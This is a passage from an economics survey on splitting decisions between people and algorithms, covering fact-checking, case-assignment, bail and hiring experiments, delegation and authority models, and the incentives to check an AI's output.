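The curve $V$ is a sufficient statistic, so the designer doesn't need to know anything else about the people. It already includes the effects of their private information, biases and effort on accuracy.

This works only if people's accuracy depends only on the probability a message conveys. A rating of 0.7 must lead to the same accuracy as a message meaning "either 0.5 or 0.9, equally likely". The designer can then use the same curve to predict what would happen if the AI gave vaguer information.

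For example, the measured curve gives an accuracy of 73% at $x = 0.24$ and 79% at $x = 0.81$. If the AI mixed equal numbers of these statements and reported only their average probability, 0.525, accuracy would fall from 76% to about 63%. The curve was approximately convex (it bends upwards), so vaguer information never helps, and people should see the AI's exact prediction whichever cases they receive.

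Agarwal and colleagues measured the curve in July 2024 with 1,501 American adults, who each assessed 30 statements based on Wikipedia. Participants saw a probability from GPT-4o, then a leading model, and could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and greater accuracy raised their chance of earning another $20.

Participants were right 73.5% of the time and GPT-4o alone would have been right 73.3% of the time, but they did well on different cases. When GPT-4o gave a probability of 0.5, its prediction was no better than a guess, while participants were right 62% of the time. When its probability was below 0.33 or above 0.69, participants were less accurate than GPT-4o, even though they had just seen its prediction.

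Automation should therefore take over outside that range. In September 2024, new participants tested this policy and four others, with 80,000 observations in all.

| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy expected from the first stage | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI when confident, people otherwise | Exact prediction | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | Average probability for the cases left to them | 74.8% | 74.7% |
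| People always | Exact prediction | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People always | One of three probability levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People always | Overall share of true statements | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Once the AI handles the confident cases, showing people its predictions for the others raises accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, a gain statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the middle range $V$ is nearly flat, so learning whether the AI's prediction is 0.4 or 0.6 hardly helps. If people must decide every case, the predictions raise their accuracy by 3.5 points, but it is still 2.6 points lower than under the best policy.

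The curve predicted all five results to within 1.6 points. It was least accurate when people saw no individual predictions, where it underestimated their accuracy. Statements that are easy for the AI are probably somewhat easier for people too, which the method's assumption does not allow for.

### Why people did worse than the AI's prediction

Participants who followed the AI's confident predictions would have matched its accuracy on those cases. People under-responded to them, either because they trusted the AI too little or because they trusted themselves too much. Agarwal and colleagues separated these explanations by estimating how participants combined their own evidence with the AI's. Overconfidence was the main problem. When participants were certain that a statement was false, it was true 29% of the time. Correcting overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, compared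 with only 0.1 for correcting distrust of the AI.

An earlier experiment with radiologists found a different cause. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and ignored the overlap between the two. The experiment led to a similar recommendation, that each case should go to a human or to the AI, but rarely to a human with AI assistance. The remedies would differ, however, because the amateur fact-checkers needed to learn how often they were wrong, while the radiologists needed to learn how much the AI could add.

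People also put in less effort when the AI was confident. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 0.5 probability of being true. Across all statements, showing the predictions reduced time and web searches by around a tenth. This did little damage to people's own judgement, except on statements that the AI rated below 0.25, where the chance that their own evidence pointed to the right answer fell by 2.7 percentage points. The best policy would automate most of these cases anyway.

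In August 2026, Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model with web access. They kept the human curve from 2024, assuming that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's. Sol alone was right 86.4% of the time, and the best division of statements between people and Sol would raise this to 86.7%. People would receive 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but on most of these they would barely do better than Sol. Requiring people to decide every statement was predicted to lower accuracy by 3.7 points with Sol, compared with 1.6 points with GPT-4o.

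### When replacing managers slowed the work

Peru's environmental enforcement agency used an algorithm to assign cases to legal analysts. These cases can lead to fines for companies, and they expire if the agency takes too long. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 95 analysts and 1,405 cases in the second half of 2023.

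The algorithm created 100 random allocations of the cases and calculated which cases the analysts had time to complete under each. The agency chose the allocation with the most cases expected to be completed by the end of the year, which gave every analyst a list. It then erased the lists of a randomly chosen control group and let managers distribute those cases among the group's analysts as they saw fit. In the final sample, 39 analysts received cases from managers and 56 from the algorithm.

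By the end of December, analysts had completed 44.1% of the cases assigned by managers and 37.8% of those assigned by the algorithm. After adjusting for economic sector and the characteristics of cases and analysts, the gap is 5.0 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.6. Adjusting for sector alone gives a gap of 4.3 points with a standard error of 4.5, which could easily be due to chance. Ferreira and Cermeño León also simulated 1,000 random reassignments of the analysts to the two groups, and about 7% produced a gap at least as large as the real one. These results are moderate evidence that the algorithm slowed the work.

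The agency also departed from the original plan by cancelling seven of the 46 lists meant for the managers' group but only two of the 58 meant for the algorithm's group. The groups still had similar recorded characteristics. Managers may also have assigned cases more carefully for a smaller group than they could have for the whole staff, which would exaggerate the benefit of discretion.

Managers knew from daily contact which analysts wrote well, understood a particular sector or worked reliably under pressure, and they used at least some of this knowledge. When managers assigned cases, a case given to an experienced analyst was 15 percentage points more likely to be complex than one given to a less experienced analyst, compared with 3 points when the algorithm assigned them. The algorithm reduced on-time completion by about 1 point for simple cases and more than 9 points for complex ones.

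Better matching is therefore a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is limited. The estimated difference between simple and complex cases is imprecise, and experienced analysts were no more likely than others to finish on time after controlling for other characteristics.

Some of the managers' knowledge was not private, since the agency's records included each analyst's experience. The algorithm did not use this information and gave every analyst in a sector a similar mix of cases. It also drew up the lists before the agency had hired 34 of the analysts, so it could not have matched cases to their skills. A better algorithm run later might have avoided part of the loss. However, Ferreira and Cermeño León cite studies of tax audits in Senegal and environmental inspections in India in which officials' discretion also proved valuable.

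The agency tested a milder use of the algorithm at the same time. For randomly selected cases, it showed analysts suggested completion dates that they could ignore. This raised on-time completion by about 4 points, with a standard error of 2.4. The gain appeared mainly in cases assigned by managers, although the difference between the two groups is too imprecise to confirm this. Some of the gain may have come from analysts prioritizing cases with suggested dates over others on the same list.

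### Comparing bias, information and outcomes

The studies reach different conclusions partly because they involve different kinds of people, information and goals.

| Study | Bias in people's aims | Value of their private information | How well the outcome matches the principal's aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffman and colleagues | Not separated from mistakes | Too low to justify many exceptions | Job tenure matters to the firms, but so does productivity |
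| Angelova and colleagues | Law permits no aim except preventing misconduct | Helps about 10% of judges beat the algorithm | Misconduct is close to the legal aim |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Small, since participants were paid for accuracy | High when the AI is uncertain, low otherwise | Accuracy is the aim, but some answer labels are wrong |
| Ferreira and Cermeño León | Not measured | Perhaps 5 points of on-time completion, though some of the information was not private | Speed was a stated aim, but decisions must also be sound |

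Each of the three field studies estimates the net effect of discretion, which combines the benefit of what people know with the harm from their biases and mistakes, but none measures bias separately. The net effect is enough to compare full discretion with automation, but not to decide how large an override to permit. For example, overrides might raise misconduct because judges know a lot but pursue other aims, or because they know little and predict badly. Limited discretion could still be useful in the first case, but in the second, judges should follow the score.

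The main objection to the findings that overrides do harm is that people may be pursuing a benefit the researchers did not measure. A manager might choose an applicant rated yellow who will leave two weeks earlier but do more work each day. That choice would look like a mistake if the researchers measured only tenure.

Hoffman and colleagues had data on output per hour for about a quarter of the hires, so they could check this for that group. Managers who made more exceptions did not hire more productive workers. The estimated effect was slightly negative, and the data rule out all but a very small gain. Teamwork is also unlikely to explain the exceptions, because these employees worked individually.

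In the bail study, Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent ones, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. The results are therefore unlikely to arise just because judges care more about violent crime than about missed court dates. They were also similar within groups defined by race, age, education and the severity of the charge, so a preference for releasing one of these groups is unlikely to explain them. A judge might still release a riskier defendant because the defendant has children to care for. The law does not allow this reason, so the judge would be failing the legal mandate, but not necessarily predicting badly.

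Other evidence suggests that judges do have aims of their own. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a re-election vote, judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendant misconduct hardly changed. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases with and without a recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, apparently because they changed the consequences of certain decisions for the judge. If a defendant reoffends, a judge who followed a recommendation may find the decision easier to defend.

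An unmeasured aim justifies a judge's override only if the principal, here the city, shares it. The city does not share a judge's aim of avoiding blame, so a judge who detains someone for that reason is biased in the sense used in delegation theory.

The same objection applies to evidence in favour of human discretion. Peru's agency wanted sound decisions as well as fast ones. Ferreira and Cermeño León found no clear difference in fines or appeals between the two groups, but they could observe these only for cases that had progressed far enough. In the fact-checking study, Agarwal and colleagues re-examined 20 of the statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the official answer, and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. If that share is typical, about 8% of all the statements have wrong or ambiguous official answers, far more than the 0.3 percentage points that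 people would add to Sol's accuracy.

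## How an algorithm changes the incentive to gather information

Overriding an algorithm helps the firm only if the manager has information the algorithm lacks, and gathering that information takes effort. The override limits derived earlier are best when the manager's information is fixed. A firm that wants the manager to gather information must also give the manager a reason to do so.

### Authority as a reason to search

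Suppose a firm wants to open a branch and a manager can look for a site. There are many sites, and they all look alike until someone investigates. One is best for the firm and earns it a profit of $B$. Another is best for the manager, perhaps because it is close to home, and gives the manager a private benefit of $b$. (In this model $b$ is not the bias.) The manager's favourite site earns the firm $\alpha B$, and the firm's favourite gives the manager $\beta b$. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which are above 0 and at most 1, measure how well each side's favourite suits the other. Some sites are so bad that opening no branch is better than choosing a site without investigating.

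This model applies the one in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) to branches. The manager chooses effort $e$, which brings personal disutility $g(e)$, and learns what every site is worth with probability $e$. The boss also investigates and learns the same with probability $E$. The manager's salary is fixed, so the only reason to search is the chance of getting a site the manager likes.

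If the boss has authority, the manager's discovery matters only when the boss has found nothing. The boss then approves the manager's proposal, since a profit of $\alpha B$ is better than none. If both are informed, the boss picks the project that is best for the firm, and the manager's search makes no difference. A manager with authority can't be overruled and so searches harder, but the firm then gets only $\alpha B$ whenever the manager is informed.

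A boss with too many departments investigates each one less and has to approve more second-best proposals, but the managers search harder because they expect the boss to overrule them less often. Aghion and Tirole conclude that, in a sense, the best organisations always operate with overloaded bosses. A cheap algorithm that investigates every site removes the overload, so managers can again expect someone to overrule them.

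### Effort when the AI advises and when it decides

Athey and colleagues replace the boss's investigation with an AI that, with probability $E$, identifies what the sites are worth at no extra cost. If it succeeds, it recommends the site the firm prefers. The manager knows $E$ but has to decide how much effort to make before finding out whether the AI has succeeded.

Suppose first that the manager has decision authority. An informed manager picks their own favourite, and an uninformed one accepts the AI's recommendation if there is one. The payoffs of the firm and the manager are

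$$u_P = e\alpha B + (1-e)EB$$

$$u_H = eb + (1-e)E\beta b - g(e)$$

The manager adds effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. Setting the derivative of $u_H$ to zero gives

$$g'(e) = (1-E\beta)\,b$$

If the AI has authority, the firm gets its favourite site whenever the AI succeeds, and the manager's proposal counts only when it fails:

$$u_P = EB + (1-E)e\alpha B$$

$$u_H = E\beta b + (1-E)eb - g(e)$$

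$$g'(e) = (1-E)\,b$$

Because $\beta$ is at most 1, the manager works at least as hard with authority as without it. A better AI lowers the manager's effort in both cases. When the manager decides, the AI's recommendation reduces the loss from being uninformed. When the AI decides, the manager's knowledge is useless whenever the AI succeeds.

Suppose $B$ and $b$ both equal 1, $\alpha = 0.8$, $\beta = 0.5$, and effort costs $e^2/2$, so its marginal cost is $e$. With $E = 0.4$, a manager with authority chooses $e = 1 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$, and the firm gets $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.72$. If the AI has authority, effort falls to 0.6 and the firm gets $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.688$.

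| Chance $E$ that the AI succeeds | Effort if the manager decides | Effort if the AI decides | Firm's payoff if the manager decides | Firm's payoff if the AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.740 | 0.712 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.720 | 0.688 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.740 | 0.728 |
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.781 | 0.800 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.845 | 0.908 |

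If the AI decides, an AI with $E$ between 0 and 0.75 leaves the firm worse off than having no AI. If the manager decides, the same is true for $E$ between 0 and 0.8. The firm should therefore ignore an AI that succeeds less than three quarters of the time and let one that succeeds more often decide.

The AI does badly in this example because, at these costs, an unaided manager always finds out what the sites are worth. (Athey and colleagues rule this out in their general model by assuming that certainty is infinitely hard to reach.) If effort costs twice as much, the unaided manager succeeds only half the time and the firm gets 0.40. The AI with $E = 0.4$ then raises the firm's payoff to 0.56 if the manager decides and to 0.544 if the AI does. A weak AI is therefore useful when the person would often have failed without it, but harmful when it displaces someone capable and well motivated.

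Authority also affects whether the manager wants the AI to improve. Aghion and Tirole ask when an agent would help the boss investigate, and their answer applies here too. A manager with authority always gains from a better AI, because it provides a better fallback. If the AI has authority, a small increase in $E$ changes the manager's payoff in proportion to $\beta - e$. At $E = 0.4$ this is $0.5 - 0.6 = -0.1$, so a manager who could teach the AI something about local sites would prefer not to.

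### When the AI should have authority

Comparing the firm's two payoffs shows that the AI should decide if

$$\frac{1-E}{1-E/\alpha} \ge \frac{e_H}{e_{AI}}$$

where $e_H$ is effort under the manager's authority and $e_{AI}$ is effort under the AI's. This applies when $E$ is below $\alpha$. If $E$ is $\alpha$ or more, the AI should always decide, because even a fully informed manager would bring the firm no more than the AI does on average.

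To find the effort ratio, Athey and colleagues use the cost function $g(e) = e^{1+\gamma}/(1+\gamma)$. A high $\gamma$ means that effort responds little to incentives. The first-order conditions then give

$$\frac{e_H}{e_{AI}} = \left(\frac{1-E\beta}{1-E}\right)^{1/\gamma}$$

The 2020 working paper prints this fraction upside down and with the exponent $\gamma$, which would mean that managers work less when they have authority. It concludes that with quadratic costs ($\gamma = 1$) the AI should decide whenever $\alpha\beta \le 1$, a condition that always holds. With the correct ratio and unit benefits, the firm's gain from giving the AI authority is

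$$E\left[\,1 + \alpha\beta - 2\alpha + (\alpha-\beta)E\,\right]$$

In the example this is $E(0.3E - 0.2)$, so the AI should have authority over the manager only if $E$ is above 2/3. The correction also reverses the role of $\gamma$. Giving the AI authority makes more sense when $\gamma$ is high, because the manager's effort then hardly falls.

A firm can also divide authority by importance. Aghion and Tirole describe bosses who can stop a project after it has started, but only at a cost, so they step in only when a lot of money is at stake. Suppose half of all branches are worth three times as much to the firm as the other half, with the same average as before, and the manager cannot tell which kind a branch is when searching. If the AI with $E = 0.4$ has authority over only the valuable half, effort is 0.7 and the firm gets 0.722 on average. This is better than giving either the AI or the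 manager authority over every branch, but only slightly better than the 0.72 the firm gets when the manager decides everything.

### Replacement, augmentation, unreliable and antagonistic AI

Athey and colleagues distinguish four types of AI by who should have authority and whether the principal would want the AI to be better.

With a replacement AI, the AI decides and the principal wants it to be as good as possible. Any AI above 0.75 in the table is of this type. With an augmentation AI, the human decides, and improvements to the AI still help because the human's effort responds only weakly to them. The example with doubled effort costs is of this type for any $E$ below 2/3. The firm's payoff with the manager in charge rises from 0.40 without an AI to 0.71 at $E = 2/3$.

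An unreliable AI has authority, but the principal deliberately makes it succeed less often than it could so that the human keeps working. This design is rarely optimal in the model. With the cost function above, the principal's payoff under AI authority is convex in $E$, so the best choice is always either the best available AI or none.

A firm can gain by deliberately choosing a less reliable AI if the manager's effort levels off as it approaches 1. Suppose effort is $e = 1-\exp(-v/\kappa)$, where $v$ is the manager's gain from being informed and a higher $\kappa$ makes effort harder. With $\kappa = 0.2$, $\alpha = 0.95$ and $\beta = 0.5$, if the best available AI has $E = 0.6$, the firm does better by giving authority to a worse one with $E = 0.2$. However, its payoff is then 0.946, only slightly more than the 0.944 it would get with no AI.

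An antagonistic AI leaves authority with the human but recommends options the human dislikes. Suppose effort in the original example costs 10% more, and the AI still succeeds with probability 0.4. If the AI recommends the firm's favourite site, the manager's effort is 0.73 and the firm gets 0.69. If it instead recommends a site worth 0.6 to the firm and 0.05 to the manager, the manager works harder to avoid having to accept the AI's choice. Effort rises to 0.89 and the firm gets 0.74, compared with 0.73 without any AI.

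An AI can antagonise managers without being bad for the firm. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020), an article about this research, describes hiring managers who prefer people who look like them. An AI trained on their past decisions would copy this bias and keep them content. An unbiased AI would give them a reason to read every application so they could argue for the candidate they like. Managers would then read applications more carefully, but hiring would also become more biased if they still made the final decision.

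The reasons for making an AI worse depend on the order of events. Suppose the AI searches first, and the firm asks the manager to search only if it finds nothing. The manager then knows that a discovery will count, and works as hard as if there were no AI. In the original example, the firm gets $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.88$, more than with no AI or with either arrangement in the table. If $e_0$ is the effort of an unaided manager, the payoff with unit benefits is $E + (1-E)\alpha e_0$, which never falls as $E$ rises. Agarwal and colleagues arrived at a similar division of work in their fact-checking experiment.

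Asking the manager second takes longer, and it works only if the AI can detect its own failures. If the AI confidently recommends a bad site, someone also has to be paid to check the cases where it appears to have succeeded.

### Removing the safe choice

A firm can motivate an agent to search for information by granting authority or by removing one of the agent's options. *The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options* (Szalay, 2005) shows that removing an option can work when the agent wants the same decision as the principal but does not want to do all the work of finding it.

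Szalay's introductory example can be restated in terms of hiring. A branch needs 8, 10 or 12 people, with probabilities 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8. The firm and the manager each lose the square of the error. A manager who investigates learns the right number. One who doesn't will hire 10, and both the firm and the manager will lose 3 on average. Information is therefore worth 3 to the manager, who will investigate only if doing so costs less than that.

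Now suppose the firm forbids hiring ten people. An uninformed manager has to choose 8 or 12 and loses 7 on average. An informed manager loses 4 if the branch needs ten people and nothing otherwise, an average of 1. Information is now worth 6 to the manager. If investigating costs 3.5, the ban makes the manager investigate, and the firm's expected loss falls from 3 to 1. The manager is worse off by 1.5, so the firm could compensate the manager fully and still be better off. If investigating costs more than 4, full compensation would exceed the firm's gain.

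The ban works because it hurts an uninformed manager every time and an informed one only a quarter of the time. Szalay sees the same logic in a trial where the judge must convict or acquit. A judge who could choose a compromise verdict would have less reason to study the evidence. But the principal has to keep to the ban. If an informed manager reports that the branch needs exactly ten people, the manager and the principal would both prefer an exception, and managers who expect exceptions will not investigate.

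When many decisions are possible, Szalay finds that the best ban removes an interval centred on the decision an uninformed agent would choose. It leaves the extremes available because banning them would make information less valuable. In one calculation, the best ban covers about 4.5% of the possible decisions when all states are equally likely, and about 17% when 99% of the probability lies at the two extremes. A ban is most useful for an agent who cares moderately about the outcome, because one who hardly cares will not respond enough to justify it and one who cares a great deal will investigate anyway.

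Banning a safe choice motivates the agent by reducing their freedom, but this is consistent with Aghion and Tirole's advice because effort depends on the difference between what an informed agent gets and what an uninformed agent gets. In the branch example with $E = 0.4$, an uninformed manager gets 0.2 whoever has authority. An informed manager gets 1 with authority and 0.8 without it, so taking authority away reduces the difference from 0.8 to 0.6. Banning a safe choice increases the difference because it mainly lowers what the uninformed manager gets.

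The two effects can occur together. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole add a safe project, which the manager knows is fairly good for the manager and bad for the firm. Suppose it gives the manager 0.6, and the boss is informed 20% of the time. With the quadratic cost and $\beta = 0.5$, the manager's effort is 0.8 if the boss has authority. Handing over authority lowers it to 0.4, because the manager can now take the safe project without searching. If the firm hands over authority but forbids the safe project, effort rises to 0.9.

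An AI's recommendation can serve as the safe project, since a manager who knows nothing can always accept it. The antagonistic AI raises effort the same way a ban does, by making that fallback less attractive.

### Gaps for an agent with a bias

Ball and Gao combine Szalay's problem with the standard one, in which the agent wants a higher decision than the principal does. The setting is the uniform-quadratic model, again with bias $b$, except that the agent learns the state only with probability $e$, which depends on effort, and otherwise learns nothing.

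Take a bias of $b = 0.1$, or two hires on the scale of twenty. A manager who learns nothing would like to hire twelve people, while the firm, with the same information, would choose ten. Suppose the firm forbids every number between ten and fourteen. The uninformed manager finds ten and fourteen equally good, and Ball and Gao assume that the manager then chooses ten, which the firm prefers.

This has two benefits. An uninformed manager now makes the decision the firm would make itself, and information becomes more valuable to the manager. With no other limits, its value rises from 0.083 to 0.093. If effort is $1-\exp(-v/\kappa)$ with $\kappa = 0.08$, the chance that the manager learns the state rises from 65% to 69%. The firm's expected loss falls from 0.039 to 0.033, and each benefit accounts for about half of the improvement. The drawback is that an informed manager whose favourite lies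 between ten and fourteen has to choose one end of the gap instead.

Ball and Gao prove that the best delegation set always takes one of three forms:

- A hollow set has a gap around the uninformed manager's favourite decision and a cap on high decisions. The cap is higher than it would be for a manager who already knew the state, because a low cap would make learning less worthwhile.
- An interval has a cap between the firm's uninformed choice and the manager's. The cap already excludes the decision the uninformed manager would like best, so no gap is needed.
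- A high-point set adds a single very high decision to an interval. Both parties consider it too high in every state, but the manager will choose it over the ordinary cap if the state is high enough. Its availability gives the manager a reason to find out whether that is the case.

In the uniform example, a hollow set is best for any bias up to 0.25, whatever the cost of effort. It is never best when the bias is about 0.36 or more, because its upper part lets the manager do too much damage. High-point sets are best only for special effort cost functions, and never for the one used here.

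The same reasoning implies that a slightly biased agent can be better for the principal than an unbiased one when the agent has to learn the state, even though the principal wants the smallest possible bias when the agent already knows it. An unbiased manager who knows nothing would hire ten people, as the firm would. The firm can punish this ignorance only by forbidding ten, which leads to a worse decision for the firm too. An uninformed manager with a small bias would like to hire slightly more than ten, so the firm can punish ignorance by forbidding that larger number while still permitting ten.

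The benefit of choosing a biased manager is modest. In the uniform example, the best bias is at most about 0.045, less than one hire. With $\kappa = 0.08$ it is 0.036, and choosing a manager with that bias instead of an unbiased one lowers the firm's loss by about 0.0007, from a little under 0.03. A firm would need to know its managers' preferences very precisely to get this benefit. The result also assumes that a manager whose investigation fails learns nothing, which makes it easy to identify the one decision that benefits an uninformed manager.

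### When effort changes the state itself

Effort can also improve the situation that the decision must suit. Gerardi, Maestri and Monzon (2024), in *Delegation with Endogenous States*, consider a manager who works to attract customers to a new branch, sees how many there are, and then decides how many people to hire. The firm and the manager agree on how many to hire for any given number of customers, but the firm also wants more customers.

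A manager with full freedom over staffing can match the staff to the number of customers, and so has no reason to attract more. Setting a minimum number of staff gives the manager a reason, because a branch with few customers will then be overstaffed. Suppose the right staffing level is uniform between $e$ and $1+e$, where $e$ is the manager's effort, the disutility of effort is $e^2/2$, and the firm sets a minimum of 0.5. The manager's expected loss from overstaffing is $(0.5-e)^3/3$, and the manager does best by choosing an effort of 0.13. The minimum leads to an expected overstaffing loss of 0.016, which the firm accepts because the effort raises the whole range of right staffing levels by 0.13.

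A gap is best in this model only if effort makes extreme outcomes more likely, as when an official can either adapt an existing project or develop a risky new one. If effort makes outcomes more moderate, the best limits are a floor and a ceiling. Inducing more effort does not always require giving the agent less freedom, because effort changes which decisions the agent will want. A firm considering Szalay's ban therefore needs to know whether its managers' work reveals the state or changes it.

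### Recruiters with better and worse algorithms

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, around 2022), the best-known test of whether a better AI makes people work less, starts from a model in which a recruiter can make an effort to learn for certain whether a candidate is good. Suppose that effort is equivalent to a fifth of the value of a right answer. If the AI is right 75% of the time, checking is worthwhile and the recruiter makes no mistakes. If the AI is right 85% of the time, checking is no longer worthwhile, so the recruiter follows the AI and accuracy falls from 100% to 85%.

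For the experiment, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters online to assess 44 applications each. They judged only whether a candidate's mathematical ability was above a threshold. The applications came from an international survey of adults that had tested this ability, so the right answers were known. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy. Some worked without AI, while the others had an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or almost 100% of the time and were told how accurate it was. They practised on the first 12 applications, and the main analysis covers the other 32.

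| AI the recruiter had | Recruiter's accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 20 seconds |
| Right 75% of the time | 75% | 30 seconds |
| Right 85% of the time | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Almost always right | 85% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the worse of the two imperfect AIs clearly spent longer on each application, by about ten seconds, although they did not click on significantly more information. The evidence for a difference in accuracy is much weaker. The share of correct answers differed by one percentage point, which could easily be chance ($p \approx 0.5$). On a ten-point scale that also counts how confident recruiters were, the advantage of those with the worse AI is borderline significant ($p \approx 0.05$).

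Popular accounts have overstated this result. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes a book in which Ethan Mollick writes that recruiters with the good AI did worse than those with a poor AI or none. In the experiment, recruiters with the good AI did slightly better than those with none, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The results also fit the theory less well than the title suggests. In the model of Athey and colleagues, people work hardest with no AI and less as the AI improves. These recruiters spent as long with the good AI as with none, and longer with the worse AI, perhaps because its unreliable recommendations gave them more to think about. Recruiters with the good AI lost accuracy by departing from its advice, not by following it blindly. They followed it on only about three quarters of the applications, and their own judgement was less accurate than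 the AI's. They were right 74% of the time, but would have been right about 85% of the time if they had always followed it.

The employer would have done best by letting the 85%-accurate AI decide alone. Making the AI less accurate would help only where people's extra effort is good enough to correct its mistakes. Dell'Acqua's model assumes that recruiters who make an effort are never wrong, but the recruiters without an AI were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

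People in the 2024 fact-checking experiment also spent less time when GPT-4o's predictions were confident, with little harm to their own judgement. The experiment compared confident and uncertain predictions from a single AI, so it does not show how people would respond to an AI that was better overall. Neither experiment varied who had decision authority, so neither tests the central prediction that people search harder when they have that authority.

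People may also withdraw effort because they misjudge the AI. In the branch example, suppose the manager believes $E$ is 0.8 when it is 0.4. If the manager decides, effort falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and the firm's payoff from 0.72 to 0.64. If the AI decides, effort falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and the payoff from 0.688 to 0.496.

Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, study such mistakes when a worker divides limited time among many projects. If workers judge the AI correctly, a better AI always raises total output, because they use the time it saves to complete more projects. The branch example had only one task, so the firm gained nothing from the effort the manager saved. If workers overrate the AI, they spend too little time on each project, and over some range a better AI lowers total output. If they underrate it, output still rises as the AI improves, but more slowly.

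People do sometimes overrate AI tools. Qi and Wang cite a 2025 experiment by the research group METR in which experienced software developers took 19% longer with the AI tools of the time but believed the tools had saved them time. The experiment doesn't show whether the developers also became less careful.

A firm does not always benefit from correcting workers' mistaken beliefs about an AI. In Qi and Wang's model, the firm pays for the AI on every project, so workers tend to start more projects, and put less care into each, than the firm would like. Workers who underrate the AI take more care and start fewer projects, which can leave the firm better off than if they judged the AI accurately.

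## Paying people to check an algorithm that is usually right

A manager who searches for a branch site may get one they like, but someone who checks an algorithm's work usually has no such stake in the result. The firm therefore has to pay the checker to be careful, without being able to observe whether they are. In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of Wharton argued that motivating this care gets harder as the algorithm improves, and named the problem the human–AI contracting paradox.

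### Why rewarding accuracy becomes expensive

Suppose a program drafts employment contracts, and a share $p$ of the drafts contain an error. A checker who puts in effort $e$, between 0 and 1, finds and corrects an error with probability $e$. Effort costs the checker $e^2/2$ dollars per contract, so complete care costs 50 cents. The final contract is therefore wrong with probability $p(1-e)$. If the firm pays $R$ for each correct contract, the checker's expected gain is

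$$R\,[1-p(1-e)]-\frac{e^2}{2}$$

The checker's expected pay rises with effort at the rate $pR$, and the marginal cost of effort is $e$, so the checker chooses $e = pR$. To get $e = 0.5$, the firm must pay $R = 5$ dollars per correct contract if one draft in ten is wrong ($p = 0.1$), and 50 dollars if one in a hundred is wrong.

Very little of this pay depends on whether the checker is careful. At $p = 0.01$, a checker who approves every draft unread earns 49.50 dollars per contract on average, and one who catches half the errors earns 49.75. The extra 25 cents is enough to motivate effort that costs the checker 12.5 cents, but the firm can offer it only by also paying for all the drafts that were already right.

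With this cost function, effort falls gradually as errors become rarer. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) describes conditions under which effort drops abruptly instead. If each unit of effort cost the checker a constant 5 cents and the reward were 1 dollar, the checker would take full care when the error rate was just above 5% and no care when it was just below.

In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li generalise the paradox. If pay is linear in the number of correct outputs and the checker is risk-neutral, the cost of keeping effort above any fixed minimum is at least proportional to $1/p$. Random spot checks do not lower this cost, because a firm that checks one contract in ten has to pay ten times as much for each one that passes.

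Their second theorem covers any payment rule that depends only on which outputs are correct and never pays less for more of them. For a risk-neutral checker, expected pay must still grow at least in proportion to $\log(1/p)$. Let $w(x)$ be expected pay when a share $x$ of the outputs is correct. Since effort raises accuracy only in proportion to $p$, the slope of $w$ has to be at least some constant divided by $p$. At the minimum effort, $p$ is proportional to the remaining error rate, $1-x$, so

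$$w'(x) \ge \frac{C}{1-x}$$

Adding up these slopes as $x$ approaches 1 gives the logarithm. It grows slowly as $p$ falls, doubling between $p = 0.1$ and $p = 0.01$, but it has no upper limit.

The proof requires one payment rule to work at every error rate. A firm that knows $p$ can pay much less for the same effort by using a rule designed for that rate. At $p = 0.01$, it could pay about 82 dollars for each batch of 100 contracts with no errors left after checking, and nothing for other batches. The checker again chooses $e = 0.5$, but expected pay is only 50 cents per contract, because one missed error now forfeits the reward for the whole batch.

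The firm has to change this rule whenever the program changes. At $p = 0.001$, the same arrangement requires batches of 1,000 contracts and a reward of about 824 dollars. If the program improves to that level and the firm keeps the old rule, effort falls to about 0.07.

### How much care is worth having

In both theorems, effort stays above a fixed minimum as errors become vanishingly rare, which makes sense for the firm only if errors are expensive. Suppose an uncaught error costs the firm $D$. If the firm could observe effort and pay for it directly, it would ask for $e = pD$, up to a maximum of 1. At $p = 0.01$, it would ask for half care or more only if an error costs at least 50 dollars. If correcting a wrong contract later costs 10 dollars, the firm should want an effort of only 0.1, so the high price of half care does not matter.

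The paradox is serious when errors are both rare and costly. The table assumes that an uncaught error costs 1,000 dollars and that the firm can reward only individual correct contracts. Full care requires $R = 1/p$, which the firm then pays for every contract. At each error rate in the table, either full care or no checking is cheaper than any level of care in between.

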